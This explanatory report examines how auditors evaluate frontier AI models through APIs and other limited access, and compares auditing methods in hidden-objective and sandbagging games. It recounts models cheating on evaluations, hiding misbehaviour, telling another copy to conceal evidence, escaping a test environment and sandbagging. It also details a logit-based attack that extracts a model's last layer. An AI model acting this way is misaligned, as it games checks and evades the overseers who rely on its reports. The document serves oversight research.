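# How auditors can examine AI models without obtaining the weights

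## What auditors ask to see and what companies want to keep secret

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of the company that built it, against some standard of safety or honesty. The most important models here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a few companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI train at great expense. These companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them, so outsiders see only what the company agrees to show.

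Regulators, and auditors and evaluators acting for the public, have a duty to check AI companies from outside. Evaluators are outside organisations that test models or review a company's safety practices. Companies often object that these checks, especially of how they use their own models internally, would expose their most valuable secrets. Researchers and auditors have proposed several arrangements to address this concern. An evaluator can test a model through an API (an interface for sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs while the model stays on the company's servers), run the audit inside secure hardware, or rely on cryptographic proofs. Companies can also open supervised inspection rooms, share documents in confidence, give evaluators a desk inside the company, or hand over summary records of use. The value of each arrangement depends on what there is to see and what harm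 could come from an evaluator seeing it.

### What a frontier model consists of

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the company adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot take the copy back.

When a user sends text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the computer passes these lists through many layers, multiplying them by weights. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The activations change with each input, but the weights stay the same. The last layer produces the logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. Software turns each logit z_i into a probability, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), picks a token, adds it to the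 text and repeats the process. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies often hide this chain of thought from ordinary users or show them a summary.

Ordinary software surrounds the model. It includes a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs, and tools that let the model run code or browse the web. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the trained object the model and the whole assembly the system. The distinction matters because the same model can power both a harmless chat window and an agent that edits a company's servers. The company also has training records, which include the data, the code, its own test results, and checkpoints (versions of the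 model saved at different points in training).

Hurel and her co-authors list four ways to examine a model: testing for dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone build a weapon), testing for propensities (such as deception or sabotage), attacking its safeguards, and studying how much better people do at a harmful task with its help. These need different materials. A capability test, for instance, works best on a version without refusal training, because a refusal hides what the model could have done.

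### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as logits or some activations. White-box access gives the auditor full use of the internals, including the weights.

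Their fourth kind, outside-the-box access, concerns the company more than the model. It covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors also read incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and records of computing power, and interview staff.

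Casper and colleagues use the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the answers. This can catch pandering but can't rule it out, because nobody can try every input. With deeper access that includes the model's activations, the auditor can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably hasn't inferred the user's politics and so can't pander to them. This is stronger evidence, though it depends on the classifier being good enough to find the signal, and Casper and colleagues admit that such tools are imperfect.

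Papers differ on what counts as black-box, grey-box or white-box access. Fine-tuning means training a model further on one's own examples. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as grey-box access when the evaluator supplies only the data, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought under black-box access, while the RUSI paper puts it under grey-box. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that an evaluator "had grey-box access" unless they also know what the evaluator received.

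An important borderline case in this debate is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets an auditor use the weights without possessing them. The auditor can run any analysis on the weights, but only on the company's servers, and can't copy them.

### The confidentiality objection in its parts

"This would expose our secrets" bundles together at least five fears, and they don't call for the same remedy.

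Theft of the weights is the most serious risk, since a thief gets the finished product and can strip out its safeguards. De facto white-box access prevents the simplest kind of theft, in which an auditor leaves with a copy, but some information could still leak. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of weights is unlikely to do much harm, whereas certain products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the parameters. A rival can also imitate a model without its weights by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. But the RUSI paper points out that the allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's API, not improper access, so barring evaluators does little to prevent distillation.

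Companies also fear that rivals will learn a model's architecture or training methods, and even modest grey-box access can reveal some of this. Charnock and colleagues cite an attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2024. It uses the fact that a model's last layer computes the logits as z = Wh, where h is a list of d activations and W is a table of weights with one row per token. The vocabulary may run to 100,000 tokens and d to a few thousand, so each list of logits contains only d independent numbers. Anyone who collects more than d lists and counts how many of them are linearly independent learns d, the width of the model, which companies often treat as confidential. The attack can also recover W itself, up to a mathematical transformation.

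Much of this information is legally a trade secret, meaning that it has commercial value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it hidden. The owner can sue people who take or leak it improperly, but the protection ends once the information becomes public. Showing it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally end the protection, so companies worry more about leaks than about the legal effect of sharing it.

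Legal privilege protects a client's confidential exchanges with its lawyers from opponents in court. In most American courts, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged memo to an outsider loses this protection, even if the outsider promises to keep it secret, and a plaintiff can then demand the memo. After an incident, the frankest account of what went wrong may well be one that the company's lawyers commissioned. Letting an auditor read it only on a secure computer doesn't solve the problem, because the company has still disclosed it to an outsider.

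Usage logs contain what customers typed into the model, including medical questions and business plans, and privacy law limits who may read them. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may restrict which information foreign nationals can see.

Finally, an audit can itself produce hazardous information. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed test transcripts may include facts about specific pathogens or working methods for getting past a model's safeguards. Unlike a leak of trade secrets to rivals, a leak of this information could endanger the public. That gives companies a defensible reason to cut passages from evaluators' reports, and companies and evaluators sometimes disagree about what an evaluator may publish.

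### The RUSI map of the risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert tried to replace the general worry with a chart. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. They sort the dangers into seven categories:

- model theft;
- capability reconstruction, where a rival gains enough know-how to build something similar;
- model manipulation, where someone tampers with the model itself;
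- jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards without changing it;
- accidental exposure;
- credential compromise, meaning stolen passwords or keys;
- access persistence, where an evaluator's access outlives the evaluation.

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers what an attacker might then do with the model. The paper rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. The table gives the ratings for five of the eight headings. A dash means that the paper lists no risk for that pair.

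| What the evaluator gets | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | medium | low | – | high | low |
| Reading the internals | high | medium | – | medium | high |
| Changing the internals | medium | – | high | high | medium |
| Settings such as the system prompt | – | – | low | medium | medium |
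| Training data | – | high | medium | low | high |
| Evaluation data and results | – | medium | low | medium | high |
| Tools around the model | – | – | – | medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | medium | low | medium | low | medium |

The paper concludes that the power to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall and that queries and evaluation results carry the least, though every row in the table carries some risk.

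Real cases support some of the ratings. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's AI supercomputing centres. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, was then leaked on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The LLaMA leak is the closest to what companies fear from auditors, but it happened because Meta gave out copies of the model, which hardly any current auditing proposal requires.

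The ratings are expert judgement, which the paper calls indicative, and Google supported the project. Two gaps matter more for internal use. The paper leaves out access by government regulators. The chart also has no row for usage logs, decision records or staff interviews, so it does not estimate the risk of sharing the material that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see.

### Evaluators as targets

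The objection is strongest when it concerns the people who would receive access, rather than the access itself. METR, a non-profit, measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews companies' safety practices, often with access to unreleased models. In February, METR (2026) described its six levels of confidentiality and the animal codenames it uses for unreleased models (such as "playful-panda"). Staff use the codenames even in conversations where everyone knows which company is meant. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs.

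In a security update of 31 August, METR (2026) reported that a researcher had put a dashboard for AI agents online in March, and that a flaw had silently disabled its login. An attacker found the dashboard, got an API key by asking an agent for it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key gave access only to public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations produce so much traffic that the extra use didn't stand out.

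In May, hackers ran a sustained campaign against METR, probing its public systems and trying to phish its staff. METR was told that they seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally left open a route to a database where some outputs from sensitive models had ended up by mistake. An independent researcher reported the hole. METR believes the attackers never found it, and calls both incidents near-misses. No company's secrets are known to have leaked, but a company's security chief could fairly conclude from the update that every evaluator with privileged access gives attackers another possible way in.

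Evaluators can also cause harm by mistake. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company, for giving one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation. The model then broke into another company's systems. This is Meta's account of its own contractor. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents.

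Evaluators who review several companies may also pass know-how from one to another without meaning to, as Charnock and colleagues concede, and evaluators change jobs. Casper and colleagues answer that AI companies constantly try to hire each other's researchers, so employees may leak more of this knowledge than auditors do. This seems right, but a company chooses to bear the risk from its own staff and gets their work in return. Casper and colleagues also doubt that, without outside legal structures, companies could hold auditors to secrecy as firmly as they hold employees.

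### Internal use and the six questions

Internal use is a company's use of its own models, released or not, in its own work, including AI research. For example, an engineer might have a model rewrite training code, or a research team might let agents run experiments overnight. A company may do this for months before it releases a model, or with a model it never releases, so a test planned for just before release would come too late or not happen at all.

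According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information on their use. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

An overseer who wants to understand internal use needs answers to six questions. The examples are invented.

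1. Which models run inside the company? Staff may have worked since spring with a checkpoint that the public will first hear of in autumn.
2. What can these models do, and what do they tend to do? A model might be excellent at finding security holes, and also in the habit of reporting that tests passed when it never ran them.
3. What tasks and permissions do they have? An agent that drafts emails is one thing. An agent that can change the code which trains its successor is another.
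4. How much of the research do they carry out? Agents might have launched one experiment in twenty last year and half of them this year.
5. Have they misbehaved, and would anyone have caught it? If an agent deletes a log file and staff review one session in a hundred, the absence of reported incidents proves little.
6. Is the model that the evaluator examined the one in use? Engineers may have trained the model further the week after the test.

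Testing a model mainly helps answer the second question, and only if the answer to the sixth is yes. Answering the others requires outside-the-box access from a company that may have reasons to leave things out. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much auditors take on trust. In the lowest of their four grades, auditors accept most of what the company tells them and can't detect an undisclosed system. In the second, they check that the model they examine is the one the company deploys, but could still miss a hidden one. Detecting large secret training runs requires the third grade, with close accounting of computing power, and the authors think that is very difficult today.

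An arrangement can therefore protect the weights perfectly and still leave all six questions open. Suppose a company lets an evaluator test its released model on a sealed machine that outputs only the scores, while the company's engineers do their daily work with a newer model that the evaluator has never heard of. The evaluator learns nothing about the newer model from the scores.

Information can also be harmful to share even when it contains no weights. An evaluator could read a monthly count of the experiments that agents launched, for example, without any access to the model. METR sorts the company information it holds into four classes by sensitivity, and it puts internal incidents in the most sensitive class, along with architecture and training methods. Keys to unreleased models are in a lower class. For most of the six questions, then, the risk of stolen weights is largely irrelevant,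 and the objection to sharing has to rest on trade secrets, privacy and legal privilege.

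## Testing through an API: the pre-release evaluations of 2026

Evaluators usually test frontier models through an API. The company gives the evaluator an account, and the evaluator sends tasks to the model for days or weeks before the public release. The weights stay on the company's servers, which is probably why companies accept this arrangement more readily than most others.

### What an evaluator's account can do

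Toby Shevlane proposed structured access in 2022 as a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private. People use the model through an interface, and the developer decides what the interface lets them do. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager looked at what outside researchers would need from such an interface, since the one customers use leaves out much of it.

A customer's account is a poor way to find out what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues explain that safeguards can hide a model's abilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave an evaluator with too few results to support statistical conclusions. A company can lift both restrictions for an evaluator. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that by default it gives outside testers models that are public or ready for release. When those aren't enough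 to answer a safety question, it has provided early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards, and "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one.

OpenAI has also let some evaluators read the raw chain of thought. One reason is to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has noticed it is being tested. An evaluator who sees only a wrong answer can't tell sandbagging from inability, but one who also reads the reasoning may be able to.

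An API can return logits or probabilities along with the text. If a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 500 tries, an evaluator who asks 100 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. But if the harmful answer starts with a distinctive token and the API reports each token's probability, the evaluator can read the 0.2% from a single reply. This works less well with models that reason before they answer, because the probability then depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that reply.

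Evaluators can also fine-tune a model through an API. The evaluator uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the evaluator tests the altered copy without obtaining its weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can both fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters would learn about harmful abilities and ways past the safeguards, which could help an attacker.

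Some of the extras protect the evaluator. OpenAI offers "zero data retention" where needed, meaning it doesn't keep the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. A company that stored a test's questions could end up training its next model on them, and the test would then measure what the model had memorized.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got unusually deep access in 2025, when it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off certain safeguards one at a time so that AISI could attack the others separately, and it turned off the system that bans suspicious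 accounts. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. None of this required AISI to hold the weights, so a company can give auditors a lot of access through an API if it wants to.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June METR (2026) published a summary of its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails. METR could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the model in Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire that METR had used in an earlier review. METR doesn't list logits or fine-tuning among the access it received, or say how many days it had.

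METR's main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR gives the model many software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol made this measurement unreliable by cheating. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

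The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR's standard method counts them as failures, which gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

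METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible, and that it didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied less on its own test than on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, which together suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the company's figures more than a reader would expect from an independent evaluation.

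METR concentrated on the model's abilities and did little to test its alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intend. It still learned that the model had bad habits, including concealing misbehaviour, from its own tests and from internal incidents that OpenAI told it about. METR found this reassuring because it thought that if OpenAI can detect and report fairly blatant misbehaviour, OpenAI would probably also detect something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. METR partly credited OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use and its practice of not training against the chain of thought, since such training would teach a model to hide its intentions.

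METR points out that this argument has an obvious weakness, because a company that catches clumsy deception hasn't shown that it catches skilled deception. In one of the incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If the next model seems to behave much better, it may be better, or it may have learned to avoid the monitors. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

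METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

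OpenAI's standard terms, excerpts of which it published in 2025, class the outputs of its non-public models as confidential. "Non-public" covers any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the date the evaluator wants to publish. In a normal pre-release test, this restriction ends when the model launches, although OpenAI still reviews the text. The restriction remains in place for models that OpenAI only ever uses internally.

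### METR and Claude Opus 5.5

In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic and asked a more ambitious question: whether using the model would now "dramatically" accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

METR had API access for 10 business days, which is decent by the field's standards. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their range extends to evaluations that last more than 20 business days. Extra time lets evaluators fix broken tests, rerun them and design new ones for the specific model. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests why that matters, since evaluators have to work out which successes were real.

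METR used five tasks. One was a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 documented steps. The speedrun is a reasonable small-scale version of AI research because finding a further improvement is the kind of work Anthropic's engineers do. Another task tested conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments.

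A test like this gives direct evidence about whether Opus 5.5 could speed up research, but much weaker evidence about whether AI had already sped up research at Anthropic, which depends on what people and models did inside the company over the preceding months. A very capable model might sit mostly unused, or a mediocre one might run thousands of experiments a day.

Anthropic answered the historical question mainly from its own records. Its *System Card* (2026), a long technical report released with the model, says that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for the company's researchers and engineers. It also says that internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI, and that findings from external testing are consistent with this. Those findings are weak support, because scores on a handful of tasks could be consistent with a wide range of speeds.

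METR said that it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and that it did not assess the model's alignment. The agreement was unpaid. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which Anthropic printed in the system card.

METR takes no payment for such evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, and it needs their cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR can buy a customer account once a closed model is released, but only the company can provide early checkpoints, versions without safeguards and the raw reasoning.

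### The terms for a government tester

Government testers aren't necessarily in a stronger position. In August, AISI disclosed results from cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the UK's AI minister told The Indian Express that the public could not use the versions AISI had tested. AISI gets models like these before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill.

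Access that relied on the companies' goodwill became uncertain within weeks. On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI might not get to test the companies' new models, and that Anthropic had already declined to submit one earlier that month. Press reports said that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reported that AISI was testing the latest generation again in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic had told the institute that nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. AISI's access depended on the US government at least as much as on any fear of losing trade secrets.

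### What logits can give away

An API keeps the weights on the company's servers, but every answer depends on the weights and so reveals a little about them. The best-known attack that exploits this, by Carlini and colleagues, finds a model's width, or hidden size, from the relation z = Wh, where z is the vector of logits, W is the output matrix and h is the final hidden state.

Suppose a model knows only 10 tokens and its last layer has a hidden size of 4. Each prompt produces 4 activations, and the model multiplies them by W, a table with 10 rows and 4 columns, to get 10 logits. An outsider sends five prompts, A to E, and gets these logits back:

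| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 6 |

Column E equals A + B − C in every row. For token 9, for example, 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. If the 10 logits could vary freely, a match in all 10 rows would be very unlikely. No such combination of A, B and C produces D, so the first four columns are independent, but every further prompt will give a column that is a combination of those four. (The combination will usually involve all four columns and awkward fractions, but the numbers here are deliberately simple.) The outsider keeps sending prompts, never finds a fifth independent column, and concludes that the hidden size is 4.

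In matrix terms, n prompts give a table Z = WH, where H has 4 rows and n columns, so the rank of Z can't exceed 4. Real APIs round their numbers, which spoils exact matches. An attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition to count the independent directions that are too large to come from rounding.

The outsider also learns a good deal about W, but can't determine it completely. If the company doubled every activation and halved every number in W, the logits would be the same. More generally, replacing W with WG and h with G⁻¹h gives an equivalent model for any invertible 4 × 4 table G. W has 40 numbers and G has 16, so the attack leaves 16 of W's 40 degrees of freedom undetermined.

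Commercial APIs rarely returned full lists of logits, so Carlini and colleagues needed a workaround. Some APIs showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bonus to the logits of chosen tokens. A log-probability is the logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token, so two tokens' log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits. An attacker can give five tokens the same large bonus, which pushes them into the top five, and then calculate the differences between their logits. If one of the five is always the same reference token, each request gives the logits of four new tokens relative to it, and three requests cover the toy vocabulary of 10.

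In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this approach on real products. For less than $20, they extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of the more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Possible defences include refusing requests that combine the bonus with log-probabilities, adding noise and limiting the number of requests.

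The leak exposes only the model's last layer, and the many layers beneath it, which do most of the computation, stay hidden. Evaluators can also often avoid the leak. A multiple-choice test, for example, needs the logits of only four tokens, A, B, C and D. However many of these four-number lists an evaluator collects, the matrix they form can't have a rank above four, so it can't reveal a hidden size in the thousands. A company that refuses to share any logits because of this attack is withholding more than it needs to.

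Distillation is harder to prevent, because the copier wants the outputs themselves. Raw reasoning is especially useful for training a rival model, since it contains the working as well as the answer, which is one reason companies hide it from customers. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic added a defence called "preserved thinking", which stops API users from editing the model's earlier context in a conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic says that this makes large-scale copying harder, and it applies to API accounts created from 31 August. An evaluator with raw reasoning and generous request limits has what a copier wants, but the company knows who the evaluator is, can count its requests, and can forbid other uses by contract, as OpenAI's published terms do. A stolen key is a more plausible danger than misuse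 by the evaluator. The thief who used METR's key for three weeks reached only public models, but the same theft would have been much worse with a key that gave access to an unreleased model's raw reasoning.

### What the API doesn't reach

An API test measures how one checkpoint performed on the evaluator's tasks, and the evaluator generally has to trust the company about which checkpoint it tested. The company's engineers may give the same model different instructions, better tools and passwords that no evaluator would get.

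In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an undisclosed model had exploited weaknesses in an internal test environment and, by OpenAI's early account, taken benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol go after hidden answers in its own test. But METR couldn't have learned from that test that OpenAI would run such agents in an environment they could escape from, or alongside a model that outsiders didn't know about.

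METR's knowledge of OpenAI's internal use in June came from the questionnaire and the incident reports, which OpenAI could have supplied without an API. METR has held for some time that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, and its *Updates* page lists a January 2025 post on why.

Estimates of the research speed-up at Anthropic allow a more direct comparison. Between 12 August and 29 October, a period that includes the Opus 5.5 test, METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7. METR said its estimate was higher because it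 included newer models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

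## Experiments that compare auditors with and without a model's internals

An API normally doesn't give evaluators access to a model's weights, activations or gradients. (A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a small change to each part of the input, or to each weight, would raise or lower some score, such as the probability of a harmful answer.) Researchers have tried to measure how much this limits evaluators by planting a secret in a model, giving auditors different kinds of access, and counting how many find it.

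### The case against black-box audits

In 2021, while lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as comparing its inputs with its outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quoted this claim in 2024, called it unsubstantiated, and argued the opposite.

The main argument against relying on black-box testing is that nobody can try every input, so testers can easily miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only the outputs can't tell whether a harmless reply came from the model or from a filter around it.

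Gradients make the search for failures more efficient because an auditor can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt would do most to bring out the harmful answer, instead of trying variations and keeping whatever works. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who computed gradients on an open model and then tried the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

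Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice. They added that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, but left open when an auditor needs deeper access.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game, in which people try to uncover a model's secret. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and then trained it not to admit this. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to encourage.

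Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed.

This result is weaker support for Casper and colleagues than it first appears, because the teams differed in their access to both the weights and the training data. A team with the training data can search it for clues without using the weights, so the result doesn't show which kind of access made the difference. The sample was also small, with four teams and one model.

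Marks and colleagues also suggested user persona sampling, a method that needs neither the weights nor the training data. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, and its secrecy training mostly applies to that role. If an auditor has the model write the user's next message instead, that message may contain information the model would have withheld as the assistant. The method requires only an API that lets the auditor control the format of the prompt. Ordinary chat accounts don't offer this, but a company could switch it on for evaluators.

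People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to act as auditors, which researchers can run as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

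### Games in which prompting won

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave models three kinds of secrets. One model gave hints about a word it would never say. Another followed an encoded instruction that it refused to decode. A third tailored its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor.

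The best methods required only control over the text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. With prefilling and user persona sampling, the auditor correctly guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Almost no method worked on the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly.

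Cywiński and colleagues also tried tools that read activations. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into simpler features that people can label, such as "female names". These tools beat the baseline in most cases but did worse than prefilling, partly because a model can refuse to answer a question without using the secret. Its activations then contain little trace of the secret.

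In an earlier draft, the same tools looked much better on the secret-word model. Cywiński and colleagues had trained that model on little besides its secret, so the secret showed up throughout its activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the tools lost much of their advantage. Evidently, an experimenter's choices can make white-box tools look good or bad even when those choices have little to do with auditing.

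In a larger experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 made ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool.

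With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its three best tools were all black-box: raw text completion (58.0%), user persona sampling (53.2%) and prefilling (51.6%). For each of these, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools did no better than chat.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse at auditing the models with the strongest secrecy training. One tool, which altered activations to push a model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often produced false confessions that misled the agent.

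Some of this is due to the agent. In one case, a model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better agent, or a patient person, might learn more from the same evidence. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in how much access outsiders need, but they released the models so others can check the results.

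The models in the hardest group had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger secrecy training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a future frontier model that was concealing something would resemble this group or the easier ones.

### A game in which prompting failed

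Auditors had much more trouble with sandbagging models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game at the UK's AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and a co-author from Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

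A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find which of five models were sandbagging, using prompts, transcripts and probes (small classifiers trained on activations, in this case to recognise deception). The team classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and labelled all three benign models as sandbaggers.

The red team had defeated the black-box methods by training the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them.

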